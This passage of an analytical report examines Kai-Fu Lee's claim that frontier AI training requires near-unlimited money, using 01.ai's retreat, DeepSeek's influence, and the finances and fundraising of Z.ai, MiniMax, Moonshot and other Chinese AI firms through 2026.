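The conclusion holds for a company that wants to profit from a general-purpose model and has no special advantage, but not for one that can charge more because its model is unusually good at something, such as programming. Lee came close to admitting this in the 企业家杂志 interview, where he said that all six Tigers, and perhaps OpenAI too, had missed the importance of programming and that only Anthropic had seen it. He didn't think another programming model was China's greatest need, but his remark implies that a developer could have done well by choosing the right speciality.

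DeepSeek is also an odd example for Lee to use, because it seems to show that a modest budget is enough. His argument makes sense only if building a model and earning money from it are separate problems. DeepSeek built an excellent model for far less than OpenAI spent, then gave it away, which it could afford to do because its founder was paying. On this view, a developer needs "bottomless" money to keep going without much income from its models, and cheaper training does little to help with that.

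Most of the argument predates the DeepSeek moment. In late 2023, a month after 01.ai's billion-dollar valuation, Lee told Osawa and Yang that China's AI start-ups were in a "qualifying round" (*Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector*). In March 2024 he warned of a "reckoning" for unprofitable companies, as Hetzner reported. Two months later, when he admitted that 01.ai would be behind GPT-5, he compared very large models to a "giant amazing spaceship" that could not take anyone from Sacramento to San Francisco (Rai, 2024). He was therefore already worried about cost, capital and the chance of coming first. DeepSeek mainly affected the price developers could charge and the quality of the free models they could adapt.

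### Did DeepSeek cause the exit?

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came out too late to have made 01.ai give up very large models, but several reports of the July 2026 interview make the order of events unclear. 贝隆 describes how DeepSeek and other open models changed the economics of training, then writes that 01.ai gave up its own models "against this background", and only afterwards dates the transfer to early 2025. The Next Web also puts DeepSeek's releases before Lee's concession.

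The low cost of training V3 did not surprise 01.ai either, since by Lee's account its own final run for Yi-Lightning had been cheaper. When Bloomberg's presenter reminded him in March 2025 that 01.ai had launched something similar months before DeepSeek, Lee did not claim credit. He replied that competition would stay fierce and named xAI and DeepSeek as the fastest-moving companies. Anything new that 01.ai learned from DeepSeek that winter was about what customers wanted and how little they now had to pay.

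Lee's claim might be easier to defend if the DeepSeek moment is dated earlier. The Bloomberg presenter suggested in November 2025 that there had been two such moments, because people in the industry were already talking about DeepSeek in late 2024. The first could even be dated to May 2024, when the low price of DeepSeek-V2 helped set off the price war. That date fits well with Lee's decision to give up the trillion-parameter Yi-XLarge within weeks, since a slow, expensive model is much harder to sell when competitors have just slashed their prices.

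The price war did not end pre-training at 01.ai. The company went on to train Yi-Lightning, which it designed to be cheap, so the low prices of 2024 at most changed the kind of model it built. It is also unclear how much DeepSeek caused the price war, since its larger competitors wanted users for their own reasons and might well have cut prices anyway. Lee was also blaming a different event when he spoke in July 2026, since Semafor dates it to 2025. DeepSeek-V2 supports a weaker claim, that DeepSeek was among the companies that made very large models unattractive for 01.ai.

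The evidence that DeepSeek mattered is much stronger for the first months of 2025. Within ten weeks, Lee went from planning a successor to Yi-Lightning to selling a platform for DeepSeek's models. He told the South China Morning Post that it had become "imperative" to make DeepSeek "our primary bet". Lee had reason to praise DeepSeek because he was promoting the new platform, but the platform itself is good evidence, since a company is unlikely to replace its own model with a competitor's without a strong reason.

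DeepSeek may have affected only the timing of 01.ai's decision to stop building frontier models. 01.ai's Yi-Lightning already faced a strong free rival from Alibaba, and most of the people who could have built a better successor were leaving. If DeepSeek had published nothing that winter, the next strong open model would probably have led 01.ai to stop within a year.

A suspicious reader might think that Lee blames DeepSeek because it is convenient. 首席人物观 complained in July 2026 that he had been telling the same story for a year, and took his well-rehearsed lines as a sign that he was ready to tell it to the stock market and large potential clients. He had a motive to do so. Lee told 企业家杂志 that same month that 01.ai had seen no chance of winning, and investors would find it easier to accept that DeepSeek had changed the whole market. He had also not mentioned DeepSeek in the anniversary speech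 or in his answer to 宋 about why the company changed direction.

Lee had already linked 01.ai's retreat to DeepSeek in March 2025, however, so he did not invent the connection for the listing. In 2025 he used DeepSeek to explain why 01.ai had given up its own smaller models for someone else's, but the 2026 reports give it as the reason the company stopped building models altogether. Some of that change may be the work of journalists, who had a few sentences to explain two decisions made months apart.

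The dates and Lee's statements fit best if 01.ai had already begun to retreat, and DeepSeek confirmed that retreat and ended the plan for smaller models. This would also explain why 宋 praised Lee in May 2026 for changing course before DeepSeek, while Semafor reported in July that he changed course because of it. 宋 was writing about the transfer to Alibaba, and Lee's point about DeepSeek is true of the decision that followed.

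01.ai's accounts may eventually provide better evidence than people's memories. If the company discloses its spending on research computing when it goes public, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, and that spending fell steeply in the second half of 2024, it will be hard to put much of the blame on DeepSeek's V3 and R1. If 01.ai spent heavily until January 2025 and then stopped, Lee's explanation will look stronger, although the departure of the training teams would also explain part of that drop.

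## The firms that kept training models, 2025 to December 2026

Of the other five AI Tigers, only Baichuan also stopped competing in general-purpose models, turning to medicine instead. Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun kept training models, which one would not expect from Lee's argument.

Like Lee, the investor Wu Shichun, founding partner of Plum Ventures, doubted the Tigers in March 2025. According to *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* (zhangxinyue, 2025), Wu said he had once thought the Tigers were preparing the ground for the big technology companies, but that even those companies now looked like stepping stones for DeepSeek. Fourteen months later, Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) counted five leading start-ups still developing general-purpose models: DeepSeek and four of the Tigers.

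### Z.ai and MiniMax

Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax had another business to pay for its research. They relied mainly on venture capital, and American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI limited how much they could raise, as The Information reported shortly before they went public. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and were among the first generative-AI companies in the world to do so, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun reportedly plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

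Z.ai and MiniMax are listed companies and have to publish accounts, which show what it cost them to keep competing in the first half of 2026. The table takes Z.ai's results from 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), converted at 6.73 yuan to the dollar, and MiniMax's from 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
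| Gross margin | 26 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $291 million | $293 million |

Z.ai and MiniMax each spent more than twice their revenue on research. Z.ai's adjusted loss, which excludes items such as shares given to staff and changes in the paper value of financial instruments, grew by 12 per cent from a year earlier, and MiniMax's more than doubled. Both companies' net losses shrank, but this is misleading because net losses include those items.

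But both were growing very fast. Z.ai told investors that its annualised revenue from selling access to models (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached $1.6 billion in August. It therefore took in about $133 million that month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. At its first-half gross margin, a year of revenue at that level would leave about $420 million after the cost of running the models, about two-thirds of what Z.ai would spend on research in a year at its first-half rate.

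Z.ai did this by changing what it sold. In the first half of 2025, 85 per cent of its revenue came from installing models on clients' own machines. A year later, 86.5 per cent came from selling access by the token, mostly because customers used its models for programming, which consumes huge numbers of tokens. According to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, Z.ai said in its interim report that the cost of delivering and maintaining custom installations did not fall much as the business grew. Z.ai was therefore moving away from custom work for companies just as Lee was staking 01.ai's future on it. The old business had a better gross margin, though, at about 49 per cent in 2025.

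MiniMax also changed direction. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said companies and developers now provided about 80 per cent of its annualised revenue, up from 30 per cent a year before, as 凤凰网's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) reported. Its annualised revenue had passed $800 million in August. MiniMax was selling its M3 model and planned a successor, M3.1, that would cost a third as much to run as M3 had at launch.

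Z.ai's share price rose and fell sharply, which changed how much money the company could raise by selling shares. It sold shares at HK$116.20 in January, and on 22 June the price reached HK$2,980, which valued the company at more than HK$1 trillion. Gordon reports that the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July sent the shares down 40 per cent in two days. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, and at the end of that month the company was worth HK$556 billion, or about $71 billion.

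### Moonshot and StepFun

Moonshot has not yet listed, so there are no comparable accounts of its research spending or losses. Its valuation has risen faster than any other firm's. Investors valued it at about $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion by August 2026, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, whose figures appear in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Moonshot raised $3.9 billion in the six months to June, according to China AI Map, an unofficial tracker. Euronews reported in October that Moonshot was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027.

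Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Gordon describes K3 as the largest open-weight model yet. It ranked among the world's top three models in Moonshot's own tests, and the independent site Arena.AI put it first, ahead of Anthropic's best public model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

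Moonshot is the most awkward case for Lee. In November 2025 he said it was more prudent for a company like Moonshot to build applications on larger firms' models. Eight months later, Moonshot had a model that was at the frontier by at least some measures, and the company charged far more for it than its Chinese rivals charged for theirs.

StepFun is a smaller, less prominent survivor among the Tigers. By February 2026 it had closed a round of more than 5 billion yuan (about $730 million) from investors including Tencent and a state-backed fund in Shanghai. It was also considering a Hong Kong listing that could raise up to $500 million. The round was roughly three times the $250 million that 01.ai was seeking in May 2024.

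### DeepSeek looks for investors

In March 2025 Lee expected DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to keep funding the company indefinitely, but in June 2026 it took outside money for the first time. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that it raised $7 billion at a valuation of roughly $50 billion. The investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national fund for the AI industry.

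DeepSeek wanted more computing capacity and also needed to retain its researchers. Rival start-ups were trying to hire them, and with a valuation from outside investors DeepSeek could offer stock options to keep them, according to China Money Network (2026).

The company gave up little in return. Commercial investors received no votes and agreed not to sell their shares for five years, while the state fund received votes and could sell at any time. Liang had pledged to pursue artificial general intelligence and keep publishing models, and his managers told investors that research would come before short-term profit. The investors' acceptance of these terms shows that they were keen to fund a frontier model, although Lee had said in March 2025 that nobody was.

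DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July, partly because Liang was annoyed by online reports of what he had told investors. By October it was raising at least $12 billion, or up to $15 billion according to some reports (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

Together the two rounds would come to at least $19 billion, about 3,400 times the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The two figures measure different things, since the new money will pay for several years of research, staff and service to customers. But DeepSeek, which had become famous for cheap training, evidently did not think it could stay near the frontier cheaply. This supports Lee's view of the cost. It also suggests that he was too optimistic about the founder's ability to fund the work and too pessimistic about investors' willingness to fund it.

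### Companies with other businesses to pay the bill

Large Chinese companies from other industries have also begun to train models, including the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building language models from scratch. According to Gordon, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 matched OpenAI and Anthropic models from about five months earlier.

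Xiaomi and Meituan pay for their models with their own money. This fits well with Lee's argument that a developer needed either a huge number of customers or a rich owner.

Their arrival contradicts the other half of his forecast, that the number of developers would shrink. It also makes it harder for start-ups to compete, because each new entrant can sell access at a loss for longer than a start-up can.

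American chip controls affect costs for all of these firms. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia chips. Those chips are scarce, while the Chinese chips that Meituan used are cheaper but less powerful.

### A tenth of the American leaders' revenue

Epoch AI estimated in autumn 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The annualised revenues in this table are Epoch AI's estimates, as 张 reports them, except for the lower DeepSeek figure, which is Rhodium's, as reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Rhodium also calculated the ratio of valuation to annualised revenue for five companies.

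| Company | Annualised revenue | Valuation as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion to $1 billion | 163 |

The companies do not all count revenue the same way. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to models and leave out, for example, revenue from advertising that AI has improved. These differences could not account for a tenfold gap.

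Part of the gap comes from price. Rhodium estimated that a typical task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's best models. Anthropic also kept about 65 per cent of its revenue after the cost of running its models, compared with about 45 per cent for DeepSeek and much less for Z.ai and MiniMax.

Developers also lose business when they release weights for free, and 张 describes a case in which Epoch AI could measure the loss. On 26 August Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and offered it on OpenRouter at half price. Within a day, 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Use of the model grew by 17 per cent over those 20 days, but Z.ai's share fell from 88 per cent to 22, so the number of tokens the company handled each day fell by 70 per cent.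 Epoch AI also estimated that DeepSeek received only about 8 per cent of what customers spent on its models.

These figures are good evidence for Lee's point that a developer can earn little from a general-purpose model when good models are free. Here the developer was competing with its own free model.

Moonshot is trying to avoid this. Its licence for K3 lets anyone download the model, but a company that sells access to it and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement. Moonshot reportedly wanted up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3. Courts may not enforce such a licence, partly because it is unclear whether a model's weights can be copyrighted.

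OpenAI and Anthropic haven't shown that training pays for itself either. Together they use up more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The Chinese start-ups also lose money, but unlike the two American companies, they have little revenue to show investors when they ask for more.

### Lee's forecast of March 2025

Lee named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance as China's eventual winners. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Edge Malaysia as *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout*, gives two versions of the forecast within a few lines. One is that just three Chinese models would survive the shake-out, and the other is that the three companies would ultimately dominate the market.

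The forecast about survival has been wrong so far. Twenty-one months after it was made, all four of the Tigers that kept going were still developing models, and Meituan, Xiaomi and miHoYo had started developing them too.

The three companies Lee named have a large share of the market. Epoch AI estimates that they earned $7.4 billion of the six leading companies' $11 billion, about two-thirds. They also run some of China's biggest AI apps. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Tongyi about 170 million and DeepSeek's app about 130 million.

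But ByteDance and Alibaba account for nearly all of that revenue, and in March 2025 it was easy to predict that two of China's richest technology companies would do well. DeepSeek was a less obvious choice, and Z.ai now earns considerably more than DeepSeek. Among developers outside China, the popular Chinese models come mostly from companies Lee didn't name. In mid-July 2026, six of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Gordon, and they came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek was the only one of Lee's three among them. OpenRouter is a poor guide to sales inside China, though, because many companies there buy directly from Alibaba's or ByteDance's cloud service.

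Lee's remark that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models" was close to the truth for the rest of 2025. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot and similar companies raised only about 9 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) from private investors that year. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) through listings and private rounds. In November 2025, Lee also doubted that any start-up could raise a tenth of what OpenAI had. If DeepSeek's October round closes as reported, the company will have raised more in 2026 than a tenth of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March of that year. Moonshot, one of the two companies Lee was asked about, is still far below that amount.

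Lee set no date for the forecast, so it could still come true. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* warns that the Chinese start-ups can keep expanding only if share prices hold up. In a long slump, ByteDance and Alibaba, unlike MiniMax, could keep training models with money from their other businesses.

### How much is "near-unlimited"?

Whether Lee's claim is true depends on how much money counts as near-unlimited. If the standard is what the leading American companies spend, the claim is false, because no Chinese start-up has that much and at least four of them train models anyway. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That figure includes the cost of serving customers, but at that rate Anthropic spends in less than six days what Z.ai and MiniMax together spent on research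 in half a year.

Lee's own January 2025 figure of $200 million to $300 million a year is a more useful standard. MiniMax and Z.ai later disclosed roughly similar spending on research computing, though by 2026 each was on course to spend about $600 million a year on research of all kinds.

If training models requires a company to be able to lose $300 million a year for several years, Lee is right that it is only for the rich. Z.ai and MiniMax can now sustain such losses, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi almost certainly can too. That makes nine companies in China alone, which is more than "a few" normally means.

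Moonshot raised most of its money after 01.ai had stopped. Its $50 billion valuation therefore doesn't show that only rich companies survive, because investors fund developers that are doing well, so every survivor ends up rich. A fair comparison would use the money each company had available in early 2025, when it had to decide whether to continue. None of the Tigers had near-unlimited money then.

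01.ai, however, probably had less time than its peers before its money ran out. It had raised little outside capital, and its revenue in 2024 was about $14 million. Z.ai and MiniMax had revenue of $106 million and $79 million in 2025, though 01.ai's revenue might also have grown by then.

### Did the money or the models come first?

Lee's defenders can point out that the surviving start-ups needed billions, and that much of it came from the companies he expected to win. WireScreen (2026) found that Tencent has invested in all five leading start-ups and Alibaba in three. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 per cent. State funds provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. On this view, the Tigers that still train models are partly an extra bet by rich companies and the government, and a start-up without such backers would have to stop training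 them.

Alibaba also backed 01.ai, but it hired 01.ai's training staff while keeping its stakes in rivals MiniMax and Moonshot. The difference may have been that those two firms still had model programmes for Alibaba to support.

The order of events at Moonshot and Z.ai suggests that good models attracted at least some of the money, and that Lee mistook a bad year for a permanent change. Moonshot was finalising a funding round at a valuation of more than $30 billion in the week after it released K3, and a month later it was worth $50 billion. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose about twentyfold between January and August, after it concentrated on programming. A company that had stopped training models in January 2025 had no new model to show investors when the market opened up a year later.

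Caixin Global attributes part of the boom to the soaring valuations of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which made investors in China willing to fund start-ups that might have similar success. Nobody at Moonshot could have counted on this in early 2025, and a company that ran out of cash before the boom would have missed it.

Survivorship bias makes the decision to keep training models look safer than it was. So many Chinese companies were building models in 2023 that people spoke of a "hundred-model war", according to *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a Caixin article reposted by Global Neighbours. If even 50 of them were start-ups, the five that Caixin now lists are one in ten. Comparisons with 01.ai rarely include the others, because few people remember them.

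Comparing 01.ai only with the other Tigers removes some of this bias, since all six had survived that first contest. Four of the other five continued, and all four are still training models. This is the best evidence against Lee's argument, but it comes from only four companies during a stock-market boom. The two that dropped out may also have done so because their prospects were worse, in which case the others' success is weak evidence of how those two would have fared had they continued.

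If 01.ai had a 25 per cent chance of becoming worth $50 billion, like Moonshot, and would otherwise have failed completely, the expected value of continuing would have been $12.5 billion, before subtracting the shares it would have had to give new investors. A venture capitalist with money in 50 companies should take that bet. For the founder of one company, stopping could still be reasonable, because he would lose the bet three times out of four. Lee had made such decisions as an investor for more than a decade, but at 01.ai he was deciding as a founder.

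## How observers judged the retreat, and what 01.ai's figures show

01.ai now fine-tunes Chinese open-weight models and installs them on clients' own machines, with software that connects each client's data. When DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes a better model, 01.ai can use it for free instead of having to compete with it. The Next Web reported that the company had about 240 employees in July 2026. That September, it shut down trials and paid access on its public model platform, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

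### What 01.ai sells

A large company often keeps its customers, stock and invoices in separate computer systems, and the same customer may have a different number in each. 01.ai's platform, Wance (万策), links these records through an "ontology", a map of the things a business deals with and how they relate. If a factory owner asks why profits fell in March, a language model can use this map to trace cancelled orders in the sales system to a late delivery in the purchasing system.

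01.ai sells versions for chief executives (Boss AI), sales managers and investment officers. It also sends engineers to work on site with clients, as Palantir does. Lee told Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times that the initial consulting fee only covers 01.ai's costs, and that its profit depends on how much extra business it brings the client. He guessed that perhaps one company in a hundred was ready for such a project.

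Lee also wants much bigger contracts than the ordinary Chinese projects he used to complain about. 01.ai now looks for deals worth around 100 million yuan (about $15 million) and turns down small ones, according to a June 2026 Huxiu article by the column 蓝字计划.

Some of 01.ai's work has little to do with office software. 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026) reports that 01.ai is helping Kazakhstan develop AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model, and a national platform for teaching about AI. In June 2026 the company set up a joint venture with the agricultural group CP to produce eggs, using sensors and robots to collect data in the henhouses and AI to help with inspection and feeding. 阑夕, a popular technology blogger, suspected that nobody, including Lee, could explain in one sentence what 01.ai does.

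About half of 01.ai's business is outside China. 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市* and TechNode take this to mean revenue, while The Next Web and Semafor write only "business", which could also mean orders.

### Orders and revenue

According to 宋's report of Lee's anniversary speech, 01.ai signed orders worth 500 million yuan (about $74 million) in 2025 and had audited revenue of 250 million yuan (about $37 million). That revenue was at most two and a half times the 2024 figure, which was above 100 million yuan. It was about a third of Z.ai's 2025 revenue and a little under half of MiniMax's.

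Lee told his staff that orders had passed 1.5 billion yuan (about $220 million) by May 2026. An auditor has checked the 2025 revenue, but no accounting rule defines what a company may count as an order. Reports also disagree about the new figure. 贝隆, writing for the financial site 格隆汇 (Gelonghui), says 01.ai signed orders worth that much in the first five months of the year. At that pace it would sign 3.6 billion yuan in twelve months, yet Lee's target for 2026 was 1.5 to 2 billion. In October, 每日经济新闻's *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资* (2026) still gave 1.5 billion as a target for the year. A few very large contracts may have come early, or the May total may have included deals that were not yet final.

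蓝字计划 estimated that 1.5 billion yuan of orders would produce 700 to 800 million yuan in revenue, assuming the same ratio as in 2025, when 01.ai's revenue was half of its orders.

That calculation shows why orders shouldn't be treated as income, but it is a poor forecast of 2026 revenue. The ratio comes from a single year, and the revenue and orders it compares may come from different contracts. Some of the 2025 revenue may have come from orders signed in 2024, and 01.ai can earn money in 2026 from contracts signed in 2025. If all of the 2025 revenue came from 2025 orders, another 250 million yuan from those orders was left to earn, and earning it in 2026 would bring that year's total to about 1 billion.

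The total could also be much lower. Government clients often take a long time to accept a finished project, and 01.ai may be unable to count the revenue until they do. 蓝字计划 reports that nearly half of the orders are annual subscriptions. A company earns subscription revenue month by month, so a one-year subscription that starts in June yields seven-twelfths of its value in that calendar year. If 01.ai earned only a quarter of its new orders in 2026 and half of what was left from 2025, its revenue would be 500 million yuan.

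Even that would be double the 2025 figure, but at 750 million yuan (about $110 million) for the year, 01.ai would earn slightly less than MiniMax did in the first half of 2026.

### When 01.ai might make a profit

Reports also differ on when Lee expects a profit. KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO* reported in May that 01.ai aimed to become profitable in 2026, and 宋 wrote that it planned to break even that year. 蓝字计划 understood the goal as breaking even in a single quarter of 2026. After the Bloomberg interview in July, 贝隆 wrote that the profit was expected in 2027.

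All of these could be true if 01.ai breaks even in late 2026 and makes its first full-year profit in 2027. But one good quarter would be weak evidence that the business is profitable, because it could result from a single client approving a large project.

蓝字计划 also suspected that Lee meant an adjusted profit, which leaves out the cost of shares and options for staff. That cost could be significant, since Lee promised employees another 20 million options in 2026. A loss after those costs would not necessarily prevent a listing, because Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong while making losses.

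The goal is plausible. 蓝字计划 cites an industry estimate that a team of 01.ai's size costs 200 to 300 million yuan a year. That alone would have used up most or all of 01.ai's 2025 revenue, so the company probably lost money that year. If 01.ai matched Z.ai's 49 per cent margin on custom installations, revenue of 750 million yuan would leave about 370 million for its remaining costs, with some staff costs already deducted. Revenue of 500 million would leave 245 million, and the company might only just break even.

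### The case that the retreat worked

Semafor concluded in July 2026 that Lee's approach "has paid off", but its evidence, the share of business from international clients, is too little to support that conclusion. Half of 01.ai's 2025 revenue would be about $19 million, and the foreign share of a company's sales can rise just because sales at home are weak. The Next Web more modestly described a strategic retreat that turned into a business, which fits the revenue figures better. It left open whether investors would reward the retreat. Both articles drew on what Lee had told Bloomberg.

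Other admirers praised Lee's timing. 宋 credited him with changing course before R1 appeared and wrote that his foresight had brought results within a year. At the annual budget Lee had estimated for a company of 01.ai's size, two more years of competing would have cost at least $400 million, more than ten times what 01.ai earned in 2025.

贝隆 defends Lee's timing more enthusiastically, calling the retreat a forward-looking strategic judgement. The article relies on company figures and on 姚璨, 01.ai's head of product, who said the company's orders rose about fivefold after it started using its own software. 贝隆 treats this increase as the best testimonial for the product, but it is weak evidence because Lee's personal sales campaign could explain much of it. Lee also gave Bloomberg a lower figure, saying orders had grown three- to fourfold.

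The news site 潮新闻 (Tide News) was similarly warm in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (2026), arguing that 01.ai had left the race to train models in order to advance into industry. The site is state-owned and based in Hangzhou, where state investors had just bought into 01.ai, so its view is hardly independent.

### Dependence on Lee

The profile column 首席人物观 doubted in July 2026 that 01.ai had much to sell besides its founder. In *一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？*, it compared the company to a consultancy built around a star partner, where clients pay for the partner's reputation and may leave when the partner does. Lee visits chief executives himself, and 01.ai named one of its products after him. The column also accused him of selling anxiety, because he warns executives that they must transform their companies with AI or be crushed by competitors that do.

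At a product launch on 9 July, someone asked Lee what 01.ai would have left without him. He answered that he was in very good health, that he only "knocks on the door the first time" and looks after key relationships, and that his team could now win orders without him. IT168's *零一万物发布会直击* (2026) reports that he also said the team's share of orders was rising, but it gives no figure.

Lee also said that he spent little of his time on sales. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told 宋 a few weeks earlier, that he had met about a hundred chief executives in a year, half of them from outside China, and had once arranged to see 30 in two days in Switzerland. The team may close more deals without him than it used to, but in mid-2026 the company still relied mainly on Lee to find large clients.

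His importance adds to another risk 蓝字计划 raised, which is that a few large government and corporate clients account for most of the orders. Losing one could change a year's results.

### Custom projects

首席人物观 also feared that 01.ai would repeat the history of an earlier group of Chinese AI companies, which had advanced technology and plenty of clients but had to adapt their systems for each client. SenseTime had a net loss of 4.31 billion yuan on revenue of 3.77 billion in 2024. CloudWalk, another maker of image-recognition software, lost 696 million yuan on revenue of 398 million. In 2025 clients still owed SenseTime more than 3.3 billion yuan in bills over three years old.

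The comparison is partly unfair, because SenseTime also spends heavily on its own models. The unpaid bills are a more relevant warning, because 01.ai also sells to governments and large organisations, which can take years to pay.

贝隆 argues that 01.ai can escape this pattern because each project should give it industry knowledge and reusable parts that make the next one quicker and cheaper. But Lee told Bloomberg that 01.ai could not meet demand because it had difficulty finding staff who spoke English, Arabic or other languages and could fly out to clients. That shortage would be smaller if software did most of the work on each project.

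Revenue per employee would be a good test of 01.ai's business model. With a staff of 240, the 2025 figure comes to about 1 million yuan per employee. Reaching 750 million yuan without hiring would take about 3 million per employee, and doing so would probably mean that 01.ai's software is reusable. If headcount has to grow as fast as sales, the company is closer to a consulting firm, and investors usually pay less for those.

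Lee answered a related objection at a Peking University event on 7 August. He agreed that sales of AI services to companies could not grow as explosively as sales of consumer products or model access, but said business clients were more loyal. He added that 01.ai was not chasing a high valuation and would go public at its own pace once it met the conditions. These remarks come from 金融界's *零一万物拟2027赴港IPO* (2026), an AI-generated summary of reporting by 凤凰WEEKLY财经, so their wording is less certain than that of his interviews.

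Loyal clients would help 01.ai recover the cost of a difficult first project, because renewals need less work. It is too early to know whether clients will be loyal to the new products, since 01.ai launched Boss AI in July 2026 and no client's one-year subscription has come up for renewal yet.

### Borrowed models and lost staff

蓝字计划 argued that when 01.ai gave up its pre-training team, it also gave up much of its technical advantage. Any competitor can download the models 01.ai uses, and some of their developers, such as Alibaba, also sell to businesses.

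Lee turns this dependence into a selling point. He told 潮新闻 that a company can control its own AI without training a model, as long as it is free to change models and suppliers. For this reason, Wance lets clients choose between several models. Lee predicted that within three years Silicon Valley's AI application companies would together be worth more than the developers of the underlying models.

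When DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, clients running its models on their own machines did not have to pay more. But developers can also tighten their licences. If installing a model for a client counts as selling access, 01.ai earned enough in 2025 to need a separate agreement with Moonshot for Kimi K3.

Competitors can offer the same choice of models, so 01.ai's advantage has to come from its ontology, its knowledge of particular industries and its engineers. That makes the departure of at least six co-founders and senior executives by June 2026 worrying. Lee has responded by offering more rewards. Besides the new options, he announced a bonus pool for valuable projects that starts at 1 million yuan and has no upper limit, and plans to name a first group of partners chosen for their results rather than their rank.

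### From a trillion parameters to eggs

In 2023, Lee believed that the AI revolution could produce trillion-dollar companies, and he wanted 01.ai to be one of them. In a TMTPost article of 3 December 2026, *从万亿参数到养鸡* ("From a trillion parameters to raising chickens"), 图图 judged the egg business to be far from that ambition. 图图 grouped Lee with the heads of Baidu, the security company 360 and Baichuan, and argued that habits from their earlier successes had held them back.

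In Lee's case the habit was an investor's impatience for returns. When 01.ai tested four consumer apps abroad in 2024, he would spend more on promoting an app only if each yuan spent brought back at least 0.6 yuan. TMTPost gives another reason for dropping the trillion-parameter model. Lee's team calculated that even if 01.ai found the money and chips, competitors might soon overtake the model, and the company would then have to pay for another.

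01.ai has plainly fallen short of Lee's ambition, but that does not show he chose badly in early 2025. By then he could no longer build the company he had imagined in 2023, and could only decide how to use his remaining money and staff. The egg business is also more reasonable than it sounds in the headline. If AI can measurably raise a farm's output, a joint venture lets 01.ai share in the gain, which is how Lee says he wants to be paid.

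### Hangzhou and the planned listing

01.ai announced on 30 October 2026 that state investors from Hangzhou and its Linping district would together invest several hundred million yuan, which could mean anything from about $30 million to more than $100 million. Under the agreement, signed two days earlier, 01.ai will move its headquarters from Beijing to Linping and set up a base there to help industrial companies adopt AI.

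Linping is a manufacturing district with many potential clients. Hangzhou Daily's *“牵手”零一万物总部项目* (2026) reports that 01.ai and the district will set up a joint fund to invest in related local companies. Linping also gives companies computing vouchers worth up to 2 million yuan a year, and says its data centre can cut their computing costs by as much as half. Lee told 潮新闻 that Hangzhou was the only city to produce a complete plan within a month, and that if 01.ai was to go public in 2027 it needed "a city that understands and supports us".

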